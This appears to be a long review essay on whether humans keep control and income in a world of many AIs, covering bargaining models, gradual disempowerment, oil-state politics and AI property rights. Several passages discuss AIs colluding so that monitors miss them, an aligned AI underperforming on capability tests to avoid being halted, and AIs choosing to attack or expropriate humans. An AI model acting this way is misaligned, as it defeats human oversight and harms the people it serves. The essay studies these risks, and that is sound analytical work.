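Here r is the chance that people with full control would correct the AI, g is the value of the goal it would lose, and c is the weight people give to control. If g is 1 and c is 0.5, the AI needs an alignment of at least 0.17 to accept human control when r is 10%, and at least 0.5 when r is 50%. The more likely people are to use their control, the more the AI must care about them to accept it. People could therefore lose control even if Barnett is right that they are cheap to feed.

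### When AIs that give less grow faster

Mohseni treats all AIs as one party in most of the model. Once there are many, competition can reduce the human share as well as raise it. Suppose that aligned AIs leave a tenth of their resources to people, misaligned ones leave nothing, and each AI grows in proportion to what it keeps. The misaligned AIs then spread if

chance of detection × fraction of resources lost < share that aligned AIs give up.

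If monitors catch 30% of misaligned AIs and take away half their resources, the expected loss is 15%. This is more than a tenth, so misaligned AIs die out. If monitors catch only 10%, the expected loss is 5%, and misaligned AIs take over. Developers also impose losses when they retire bad models, as do customers when they stop using them, so people can influence which AIs spread.

The monitors may be AIs too. If misaligned AIs do not report each other, detection becomes less likely as they multiply. With a detection rate that starts at 30%, misaligned AIs die out if they hold less than a third of the AIs' resources, but take over if they hold more. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

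Another of Mohseni's results weakens the hope that a minority of aligned AIs could look after humanity. Every AI that cares about people benefits when another AI supports those people, so each has an incentive to leave that support to others. The AIs that do provide it grow more slowly. If even one AI with resources of its own cares too little, the human share eventually falls to the baseline or below.

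The proof does not establish how long this would take. Christiano's calculation about shareholders suggests that it could be very slow if supporting people cost little. The result also leaves out the possibility that aligned AIs or governments would make the other AIs contribute.

Competition among developers may also make AIs harder to satisfy. Yudkowsky argues that if a company built an AI that was content with a single solar panel in the woods, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. Even if one company were happy with an undemanding AI, others would keep building more profitable ones.

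### Does leverage have to shrink?

Mohseni assumes that more capable AIs will need people less and that the damage people can do will shrink compared with what the AIs produce. The model does not prove either assumption.

AIs will probably become more independent if they learn to do all human work and robots can build and maintain the whole supply chain for computing. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thinks a population of AIs able to survive and grow indefinitely without humans could plausibly exist within five to ten years. A discussion with her in Asterisk, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, suggests earlier signs to watch, such as how many people a given number of AIs needs, and whether those people need expertise or can simply follow an AI's directions. People who only follow directions are easy to replace, so they would have little leverage even while AIs needed somebody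 to do the work.

People might also keep finding new tasks that only they can do, so that AIs never become fully independent. Even a very small role could then be enough to maintain human welfare. If AI made resources 100 times as productive in human hands, people would need only a hundredth of them to match their old welfare, and trade could secure that share until independence reached 0.99. But a partner that is no longer needed can disappear. Nearly all complex cells contain mitochondria, which help supply their energy and do other essential work. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do the work it had needed them for.

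The assumption about damage is less certain. If people could destroy ten data centres, that would matter less to AIs with a million than to AIs with twenty. But a switch that cut the power to every data centre would stop the same fraction of output however productive the AIs were. Mohseni advises people to preserve their ability to do such damage, which would be difficult if AIs built and guarded their own power stations.

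People could also use their leverage early, by refusing to let AIs become independent without a binding promise about later terms. But an AI that expects to grow stronger would have the same trouble making such a promise believable as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's rival AGIs. In one of Mohseni's examples, people with no binding promise stop the transition in 65% of the future conditions considered, although both sides could have gained from continuing. With an alignment of 0.8, the figure rises to 86%, because people already have a better deal to lose. It falls to zero once alignment is slightly above 0.995.

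To stop in time, people would have to know how capable the AIs were. If they halted every AI they found to be highly capable, even an aligned AI would have a reason to do badly on tests to avoid being halted. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

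## Governments that no longer need their citizens' work

Mohseni's model treats people as a single party that bargains for itself. In practice, people would mostly have to act through governments, which can tax the owners of AI, limit what AIs may do or order firms to switch AIs off. Governments could do this no matter how many AIs there were, as long as they still answered to their citizens. Several writers doubt that governments would keep answering to them for long. Governments have always needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and AI could end that need.

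### Why rulers shared power

For most of history only a small minority had political rights. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why the people who held power gave some of it away, and concludes that they often had practical reasons. Rulers found it easier to raise large armies when they gave recruits political rights, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Wars were also expensive, and citizens who paid higher taxes asked for a vote in return. As industry grew, its owners came to depend on educated workers, which made public schooling more attractive to the people in power.

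Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Von Knebel points out that schooling could take decades to pay off, and that any one factory owner would receive only a tiny part of the benefit. Rulers may also have acted out of fear. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced electoral reform in Britain, reportedly wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. But people can frighten a government without guns, for example by going on strike. The review also concentrates on reforms that rulers started or helped along, so it was likely to find more bargains than defeats.

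Rulers who can get armed force in other ways have less need to bargain with their citizens. Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development* describes research by Jacob Hariri and Asger Wingender on countries whose weapons are more advanced than their economies. Western Europe began to democratise before modern weapons existed. Rulers elsewhere could later buy those weapons and use them against their own people long before their countries had developed industries or legal systems like Western Europe's. They still needed soldiers to fire the weapons, but AI might remove that need.

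Rulers' need for their citizens explains why they granted rights better than it explains why they left those rights in place. After a war, a ruler who no longer needed soldiers could have taken back the vote. Von Knebel argues that rights lasted because democracies have done better than dictatorships. In one study, income per person rose by about 20% after countries became democratic, and democracies have also won more than their share of wars. If AI gave dictatorships the same advantages, this reason for keeping democracy would disappear too. But rights may also last because people get used to them and defend them. In that case, a government might go on answering to its citizens long after it had stopped needing them.

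### Losing influence over the economy, culture and the state

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply this reasoning to the economy and culture as well as the state. They argue that people influence all three deliberately, when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also by being needed to keep them running. A state or an economy that ruined the people it depended on would eventually fail. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate choice, and that we overlook it because it has always been there.

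In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody pays for their work. If AI did the work, wages would shrink and firms would have less reason to produce what people want. Competition would also push firms to let AI make more of their decisions, as in Critch's Production Web scenario.

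Part of this change could come before AI is good enough to replace workers. Students have little reason to spend years learning a job they expect AI to take over, and employers have little reason to train them. Taxes also favour machines over workers. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that American taxes add around 25% to the cost of labour but only 5% to the cost of things like software and equipment.

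Culture, meaning beliefs, customs and art, has needed people to pass it on. An ideology that destroyed its own community of believers therefore tended to disappear too, which limited the harm it could do. AIs can now write, recommend and read, so a harmful idea might eventually spread without a healthy human community to sustain it.

Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and occasionally hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. A few lines of instructions can now bring out a similar character in models from other companies. Sydney did little damage and became famous because people found it fascinating, so the example shows only that AIs can help keep a cultural pattern alive. To illustrate a milder future,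 Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists from these cultures have better tools and a wider audience than ever, but the cultures have little influence over the countries around them.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. In some, a user repeatedly asked for romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

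Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe risks seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. Users rated the riskier conversations higher than average, so companies that train AIs to please their customers may make the problem worse. The figures mostly describe the risk that one conversation poses to one person, and do not show whether people as a group are losing influence over culture or government.

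The state depends on people for money, force and administration. Even a dictator needs guards, and guards can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law. With AI, a government could instead tax AI companies and rely on constant surveillance, autonomous weapons and AI administrators that never object. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AIs which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean.

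### How one loss leads to another

People might hope to use influence in one area to protect themselves in another. If they lost their wages, for example, they could vote for a government that taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this could work for a time, but would make people depend on the government more than ever. Today a government loses tax revenue when a million people stop working, but a government that supported those people would save money by cutting off their payments.

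Other remedies have similar drawbacks. A government that protected citizens from manipulative AI content would gain more power over what they read. If citizens voted directly on more decisions, whoever shaped their opinions would gain power. Companies can also use their profits to influence laws and opinions, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

No AI has to plan any of this. Companies oppose regulation because it would reduce their profits, and governments build AI because they fear falling behind other countries. People who enjoy the company of AI partners try to make such relationships more acceptable. All this could happen even if every AI followed its instructions and thousands of different AIs shared the work. Aligning each AI with its user would not be enough to prevent it, because the users' separate choices make people less necessary.

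Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people could eventually die out, because they need land and energy that the automated economy could put to other uses. This claim is harder to establish than the claim that people would lose influence. If AIs obey their owners, some people still decide how to use the land, and Christiano's question to Critch applies again: why would those people let the economy destroy what they need? Kulveit and colleagues reply in part that AI work may become too fast and complex for anyone to supervise. That is possible, but Christiano's view is that a loyal AI would still explain to its owners what is happening.

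### States that live on oil

Drago and Laine, in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (April 2025), focus on the incentives of governments and companies. They think that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. A technology company offers free meals and does its engineers' laundry because it needs the engineers. A government builds schools partly because educated citizens pay more tax.

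Rentier states already get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxes on their citizens. Many of them have grown more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that AGI would be more like oil than like the plough or the computer. It takes enormous investment to develop, a few companies and states are likely to control it, and it could bring them revenue without the work of most citizens. A government that did not need educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers.

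Like Kulveit and colleagues' argument, Drago and Laine's in *The Intelligence Curse* does not require a dominant or hostile AI. They expect a multipolar outcome because they think AI will improve too gradually for the first developer to gain an overwhelming lead. They also think competition would make matters worse, since a country that taxed AI companies to support its citizens might fall behind one that let the companies reinvest the money.

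In their account, the people who own or govern AI keep control, at least for a while, and everyone else loses it. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, think that even politicians and company directors could end up with little real influence.

Some oil states have treated their people much better than others. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services and reduced child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the rate fell only from 263 to 109, and a small group around the president kept most of the money.

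The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, attribute the difference to threats to the rulers. Where a revolt seemed likely, as in Oman, rulers built a welfare state to prevent it. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect a revolt early and put it down with drones. Oman also shows that people can live much better without gaining control over their government. Its citizens received schools and hospitals but could not vote out the ruler who provided them.

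### Does oil prevent democracy?

The political scientist Michael Ross has long argued that oil helps dictators stay in power, because they can use the money to keep taxes low and reward their supporters. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparisons between countries can mislead. A badly run country that fails to develop other industries will depend on oil and may also stay undemocratic, even if the oil had no effect on its politics.

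To avoid this problem, Haber and Menaldo studied how each country changed over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They measured democracy on a scale from 0 to 100 and graphed it against resource income for 53 countries that relied on natural resources. More resource income seemed to go with less democracy in only 8 countries and with more democracy in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Their main statistical model, which covered 163 countries, also showed no sign that oil made countries less democratic.

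Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. They found no clear harm before the 1970s and a strong effect after about 1980. Data from most of the earlier years could show little about oil's effect, because no country produced as much as $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

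Andersen and Ross also noticed that a country can become more democratic even if oil is holding it back, so judging oil's effect requires comparing countries that rely on it with countries that don't. Countries that relied on oil became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries did so much faster.

| Period | How often undemocratic countries became democratic |
|---|---|
| 1940 to 1980 | Oil producers and other countries did so at almost the same rate |
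| After 1980, counting countries with at least $100 of oil per person as producers | Other countries did so more than twice as often |
| After 1980, counting only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers | Other countries did so five times as often |

Andersen and Ross think the change came when governments got control of the money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then renegotiated contracts or seized the companies' assets, and by one estimate raised their share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Oil-rich dictators could therefore afford to resist the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s. Andersen and Ross admit they cannot prove this explanation, because the data on nationalisation are too poor.

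The size of the effect is uncertain too. Assuming it began in 1980, the estimate is that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by about 1 point over five years. Assuming it began in 1984, the estimate is 4.7 points. Oil explained only about 3% of the variation in oil producers' scores after 1984. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low because their models combine dictatorships with democracies. Other studies suggest that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on democracies.

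Ross is a party to this dispute, so his paper with Andersen is not a neutral verdict. But they used their opponents' data and found the harmful effect whichever year from 1982 to 1990 they chose as its start. In *Politics of the resource curse*, Ross writes of "many unresolved puzzles" in this research. The evidence supports the limited conclusion that, since about 1980, oil money has probably helped dictatorships last. It gives much less reason to expect that a democracy would collapse because it found a new source of revenue.

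If Andersen and Ross are right about the cause, AI's effect on government would depend on who received the profits. AI companies that paid little tax would resemble the foreign oil companies before the 1970s. They might become very powerful, but they would not make governments financially independent of citizens. Heavy taxes on AI would give governments the money to support people, but would also make their finances more like those of an oil state.

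Von Knebel reports another explanation for the link between oil and dictatorship. Oil wells cannot be moved abroad, so their owners have more to lose from voters who want to tax them, and more reason to oppose democracy. This theory fits AI less well, because a company can copy a model to another country in hours, although it cannot move a power station or a data centre so easily.

### What Norway shows

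Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. It has one of the highest standards of living in the world, and its government has invested its oil income in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

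Norway therefore shows that resource wealth need not ruin a government, but its example is hard to copy. The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to Norway's finance ministry, points out that it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had honest officials, working courts and a critical press when it discovered oil. Other rich democracies have many of these advantages, so they have more reason for hope than a dictatorship that acquires AGI.

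But oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue. Norwegians still do most of the country's work, and its government would be in serious trouble if they stopped. Even Saudi Arabia, where oil brings in about 75%, needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army. All the research on oil concerns governments that acquired another source of income while they still needed people. No country has yet had a government that could do without its citizens' work, so it is unclear whether such a government would behave worse than any oil state or whether old habits would restrain it.

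### Pensioners

Most pensioners do no paid work, but in rich democracies they keep their votes and receive a large part of public spending. They do not seem to need the leverage of being able to strike. If governments can respond to millions of people who have stopped working, perhaps they would also respond to a whole population that had stopped working.

However, pensioners depend on the work of others. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment provided just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024, and 46% in the United Kingdom. If the American taxes fell by half and nothing else changed, the government would lose about a third of its revenue. Taxing an economy full of productive AIs could replace the money, but owners might move their capital abroad, and taxes on capital can be costly. In research at the International Monetary Fund, a 15% tax on income from capital in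 the United Kingdom reduced households' total income by more than twice what it raised.

Pensioners also rely on workers politically. Workers have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves, so they would object if a government abolished pensions. Those workers include the police, soldiers and civil servants who would have to carry out the decision. In a fully automated society everyone would be in a pensioner's position, with no workers to take their side.

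Elections still give some grounds for hope. Politicians need votes to win, and a retired voter's ballot counts as much as an engineer's, so people have influence whether or not they work, as long as governments hold fair elections and accept the results. In the past, a leader who tried to cancel an election needed enough soldiers and officials willing to help. If AIs could do that work instead, voters would have to rely on the AIs being built to follow the law, or on people in power choosing to respect it.

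### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues that forecasts of gradual disempowerment leave out how societies react. Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues describe people as onlookers while technology develops. Their account includes many ways in which one loss makes another more likely, but hardly any in which a loss provokes people to reverse it.

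Jedlička thinks the first thing missing is what people believe about AI. Even a sound bank will fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may act long before it could. Jedlička calls a sudden social change caused by such expectations a "social singularity", and thinks it might redirect or stop AI development before AGI arrives.

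People also have to organise to act on their beliefs. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise, but people whose incomes depend on AI would oppose them. The result could be a long political conflict, and forecasters should consider how each side might win it.

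Early decisions can be hard to reverse, so the outcome may depend on when people act. In 1846 the British parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and later builders had to follow its choice. Disempowerment might also happen in some places and not in others. Jedlička expects the European Union's labour laws and social security to soften the effects of AI, and the Chinese Communist Party to control the use of AI more tightly than the American government does.

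Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice the danger and stop it, and they suggest remedies including mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue. But they say little about who would fight for these measures or when they might succeed. Recent strikes suggest that timing matters a great deal, because the workers' success depended on their employers still needing them. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after striking for nearly five months. American dockworkers later failed to get a complete ban on automation but won protection against fully automated equipment.

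Jedlička's argument is therefore strongest while people still have leverage. It does not explain how a protest movement would win once the government can replace both the strikers and the police. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. Events might also follow the gradual forecast for a long time before people suddenly revolt.

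Differences between countries are an advantage of a multipolar world, since people can see that another arrangement is possible and perhaps move to a country that has it. These differences help less if countries have to copy whichever rival is strongest. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies might be those with the least powerful citizens. Cautious countries would then need allies, defences or an agreement with their rivals to stay cautious.

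### Would spreading AI give people leverage again?

Drago and Laine propose spreading AI as widely as possible, so that ordinary people remain economically important. They reject plans to put all advanced AI under one national project, because whoever ran it would control most of the economy. To make wide access safe, they want governments to invest heavily in defences, such as software with fewer flaws and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They also want to strengthen democratic institutions, but doubt that these would stay loyal to people who had lost all economic power.

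In the short term, *The Intelligence Curse* recommends AI tools that work best with a person in charge. A small business could train a model on its own records and use it to sell knowledge that a large AI company doesn't have. As long as people with AI do better work than AI alone, companies and governments have a reason to invest in people. These tools would also give people more time to save money, buy shares in the new economy and organise politically.

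That period may be short. In 2025 Drago and Laine expected it to last at least a few years, partly because METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had found that the length of software task an AI could complete was doubling every seven months. On that trend, it would have been almost seven years before AIs could complete month-long tasks with 80% accuracy. METR's later measurements pointed to a faster pace.

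Once AI alone does better than a person working with AI, giving everyone access to AI no longer makes their work necessary. A person with an AI assistant would have nothing to offer that a company couldn't get by running another copy of the AI. Drago and Laine accept that people who can compete economically will become "rarer and rarer", and expect the human role to shift towards owning and directing AIs.

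The spread of a technology can spread power, as it did when iron replaced bronze in weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it and dominate everyone else. Iron was common enough to equip large armies, and power and wealth became less concentrated. But iron weapons gave ordinary people power because rulers needed those people to carry them. Cheap drones that fight by themselves might be as plentiful as iron without giving the people around their owner any say.

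Wide ownership of computers could still help. If a government collected its taxes from ten million households that each owned some of the country's computers, instead of from three companies, it would no longer face the threat of those companies leaving together, and it would have to consider what the households might do. But this leverage is less secure than workers' leverage, because a computer works just as well for whoever takes it, whereas a government that seizes a hospital still has to persuade the doctors to treat patients.

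## Whether property and law would protect people whose work has no value

A household that owned some of the country's computers could live on the income for as long as nobody took them away. The best remaining defence of a multipolar world is that nobody would take people's property, because AIs would need secure property among themselves. People could then live on capital, pensions or government payments, as retired people do now. If this is right, they would not need the leverage that comes from work, and having many AIs would provide some of their protection.

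### Income without work

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to push wages down, perhaps below subsistence, yet make most people far richer. Besides wages, people receive rent, dividends, pensions and welfare payments, which could all grow along with an economy that no longer needed workers.

Barnett and colleagues' main comparison is with Qatar. Migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, but most government benefits go only to citizens, who can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. After full automation, AIs would take the place of the migrants, and humans that of the citizens. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if American tax revenue grew tenfold along with the economy, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. That would cost around $40 trillion, more than the American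 economy produces now but only about 13% of the output of an economy ten times as large.

The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join it. They have an interest in the conclusion, but their figures are plausible. It is less certain that people would receive the money. As wages fell, employment taxes would raise less, so the government would have to tax the owners of AI much more heavily.

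Barnett and colleagues expect governments to share the wealth because they have done so for a century. Social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10% of national income to between 15% and 35%. Rich people would presumably have abolished progressive taxes if they could have. This is good evidence about the past, but throughout that period governments and rich people needed everyone else's work.

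Most families in rich countries own something, such as a home or a retirement fund, and Barnett and colleagues think a small amount would be enough. If assets grew tenfold in value and earned 5% a year, someone who now has $10,000 would have an income of $5,000 a year. If they grew 100-fold, the income would be $50,000. People who own no assets would get none of this income, however fast the economy grew. Federal Reserve figures show that the poorer half of American households own about 2.5% of the country's household wealth, while the richest tenth own about two-thirds. The World Inequality Lab estimates that the poorer half of humanity owns about 2% of the world's wealth.

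*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that full automation might freeze people's relative wealth. Nobody could get rich by working or by founding a company, and equally good AI advisers would earn everyone the same return. A person who started with $10 million would always have 1,000 times as much as a person who started with $10,000. The poorer person might live very well, but could catch up only through redistribution.

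Barnett and colleagues accept that people without capital might starve, but they consider this risk small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies". Most people are not citizens of such countries. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that a few rich countries have most of the advanced chips and nearly all the leading AI companies. Qatar pays generous pensions to its citizens, but not to the Nepalese families whose sons built its stadiums. *Life after work* therefore promises income to people who own capital and to people whose governments can tax AI and choose to share the proceeds, but it doesn't promise anyone control.

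### Why AIs might keep a law that protects humans

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson considers how people could keep their property. He asks what you would look for if you had to move to another country. If you could still work, you would want to live among people who valued your skills. If you were retiring, you would care more about low prices and safety from theft. You wouldn't worry much about the inhabitants' values in either case, as long as they obeyed the law.

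Hanson thinks we should judge future AIs in the same way. If they kept the peace with us under the law they used among themselves, our savings should buy us a "comfortable if not central place" in their world. He is describing income and safety for people who own something, and he openly accepts that humans would not be in control.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, points out that an AI that wanted people to be happy would do far more for them than one that merely traded with them. But Hanson doubts that anyone could guarantee such values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he argues that it would be easier and safer for each generation to pay the next to preserve particular loyalties, and to enforce those contracts, than to prove that no later AI could acquire bad values.

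AIs might keep property law for themselves and drop humans from it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* gives two reasons why this could be difficult even if the AIs don't care about people. It describes law as a promise by everybody in a large group to side with whoever is under attack. First, to rob a minority, the attackers must persuade members who hold most of the group's power to change sides, and anyone they approach can report them. Second, a successful robbery makes the next one easier to organise, and some of the attackers may be the next victims.

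Guive Assadi applies this kind of reasoning to humans who do no work. In an interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argues that AIs would respect human property because seizing it might damage the capital markets they all use. *Against Coercion* (2026) likewise predicts that AIs will value legal rights partly as protection against one another.

Here the number of AIs does matter, since a single dominant AI would have no reason to fear being robbed next. A simple calculation shows how strong this fear would have to be. Suppose that humans own a fraction h of all wealth, and that AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − h). If each AI then has a chance p of losing everything in a later robbery, it gains on average only if

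(1 − p) ÷ (1 − h) > 1, or more simply p < h.

If humans owned half of everything, AIs would gain by robbing them unless the AIs had at least a 50% chance of being robbed next. If humans owned 1%, a 1% chance would be enough to deter the AIs. People might therefore become safer as their share of a growing economy fell. This is encouraging because Hanson expects them to become richer in absolute terms while their share shrinks. Any cost of seizing the property would deter the AIs further.

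But p could be almost zero if AIs regarded humans as a special case. When a minority is clearly different from everyone else, the robbers can expect to stop after robbing it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* therefore recommends blurring the line between humans and AIs, with many kinds of robots, mixtures of human and machine, and one law for all of them. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson similarly wants uploads to live and work among ordinary people and to borrow, lend and sell through the same institutions. Having many powerful AIs rather than a few would also help, because a larger conspiracy is harder to keep secret.

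### Giving AIs the right to trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) worry more about war than poverty. They observe that an AI is legally its owner's property, so a company can delete or retrain one that has the wrong goals. This gives the AI a reason to resist and gives people a reason to act before it can. The table shows the payoffs Salib and Goldstein use to illustrate this.

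| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans get 5,000, AIs get 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans get 0, AIs get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get only 1,000.

A treaty would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each side, slightly more than winning a war. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so courts could fine it for breaking the law. As evidence that trade discourages violence, Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus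 and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today.

The proposal is meant to protect humanity as a whole from violent conflict, and it might also bring great wealth. Humans would stay in charge of the law at first, since AIs would not need the vote. But the safety comes from trade rather than from competition among AIs. The model treats all AIs as one player, which Salib and Goldstein think may be realistic for the first AGI and its copies.

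Peace in the model depends on both sides expecting to trade for a long time. Suppose that after each deal there is a 0.1% chance that people will shut the AI down. The AI can then expect about 1,000 deals worth a total of 3,000, which is less than a successful attack is worth. An AI that expected to outgrow its need for people could also trade with them until then and attack afterwards.

Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit. They apply their argument only to moderately powerful AIs, and exclude those that could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from it. If the first candidates for legal rights were that powerful, Salib and Goldstein write, humanity would die whether or not people granted the rights.

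They hope such AIs are a long way off because, like Smith, they think comparative advantage could keep human work valuable unless energy is scarce.

To delay the danger, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight and would make them report how they used their computing power. The penalty would depend on how much a violation helped the AI become ungovernable, even if the violation had done no harm yet. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. People could manage without those chips much more easily than AIs could.

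Some of these precautions conflict with the argument about precedent. A law that denied AIs the vote, privacy and the freedom to copy themselves would draw a legal line between AIs and humans, which could later let AIs treat humans as a special case. But if AIs had all the rights people have, they could soon outnumber human voters. People may therefore have to choose between keeping political control for now and building a legal order that AIs would want to preserve.

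### Groups that kept their property and groups that lost it

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson observes that everyone else could together kill or enslave retired people, but nobody does. The law may be one reason, and another may be that workers expect to retire one day. An AI doesn't share that second reason because it will never be an elderly human, but it may expect to become outdated and want a rule that protects the obsolete.

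Minority shareholders are a better test because their protection doesn't depend on anyone's affection for them. An investor who owns 1% of a company can't outvote the majority but usually receives the same dividend per share. A company that cheated small investors would find it harder to raise money, which is Assadi's argument on a small scale. But small investors can also go to a court that the majority shareholder doesn't run. Even when the law works perfectly, it gives them an income but not control of the company.

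Salib and Goldstein also give the example of foreign companies and immigrants, who often have no vote in the country where they do business. Governments still enforce their contracts and seldom tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because the country would otherwise lose the benefit of dealing with them. That reason is weaker for people who have nothing to offer.

Their footnotes contain a much worse case. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent, took everything its victims owned and used the money to find more victims. Foreigners could not recover loans from imprisoned merchants, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. Assadi expects this kind of damage to credit to deter AIs, but it did not stop the Inquisition, which kept the money while the rest of the country bore most of the losses. An AI might do the same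 if it could keep what it seized while others suffered from the loss of confidence.

*The case for AI property rights*, an essay by Assadi, notes that societies as different as the Roman Republic, Song China and modern America have all had private property. This is a good reason to expect that AIs would have some form of it too. But a society's property law can last a long time and still leave many people out. Roman law protected the property of slave owners, which included their slaves.

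The United States securely protected property among settlers while it dispossessed Indigenous nations. In 1823 the Supreme Court ruled that these nations could occupy their land but could not sell it to private buyers. Starting in 1887, Congress divided many reservations into individual plots and opened much of the remaining land to settlers. Indigenous landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. Courts and land offices carried out much of this dispossession, and few settlers had reason to fear losing their own land in the same way.

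A government run by AIs could even dispossess people with a tax that applied equally to everyone. Suppose a family earns $30,000 a year from a farm, but AIs could earn $300,000 from the same land and would pay $3 million for it. A 2% tax on land value would take $60,000 a year, which an AI could easily afford but the family could not. The family would get a high price for the farm, but would then have to find somewhere to live when other land had become just as expensive.

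*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* quotes Beren Millidge, who compares people living on capital in an AI economy to the landed aristocracies of the past. Those aristocracies controlled politics as well as land. A commenter on *Give AIs a stake in the future* doubts that any group has ever kept its political power after losing all its economic power, and mentions European aristocrats as an example. Many British aristocrats kept their estates after the House of Lords lost most of its power, while Russian aristocrats lost their land, and often their lives, after 1917.

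### Who would enforce the law

Minority shareholders and foreign companies can rely on an authority stronger than anyone who wants to rob them. Human police and courts could protect people in the same way only if they could still overpower AIs and understand what the AIs were doing, in which case people would already have a good deal of control. Otherwise, someone else would have to enforce the law on people's behalf.

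Mohseni argues that this brings back the alignment problem. If the enforcer is another AI, it matters whether that AI cares about people. If the AIs obey the law because of a constraint inside them, that constraint is a form of alignment.

If the argument about precedent is right, even AIs that cared nothing for people might enforce the law to protect themselves. They would have to restrain one another and believe that robbing humans endangered everyone's property. This is the best reason to think that many AIs would be safer than one after human work had lost its value. It is weakest in cases that affect only humans. An AI court might punish the theft of a human's data centre, because the theft could alarm every other owner, but ignore a dispute over a human's flat.

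People would also have to know when someone had cheated them. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, Arnold draws on the novel *Accelerando*, in which something like property rights survives but AIs trade too fast for ordinary humans to take part. People in that position would need AI trustees to manage their wealth. Today a judge can read a trustee's accounts and dismiss the trustee for dishonesty. If no human could follow the accounts, the owners would have to trust the trustee or another AI that checked its work.

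### Commitments made while people still have leverage

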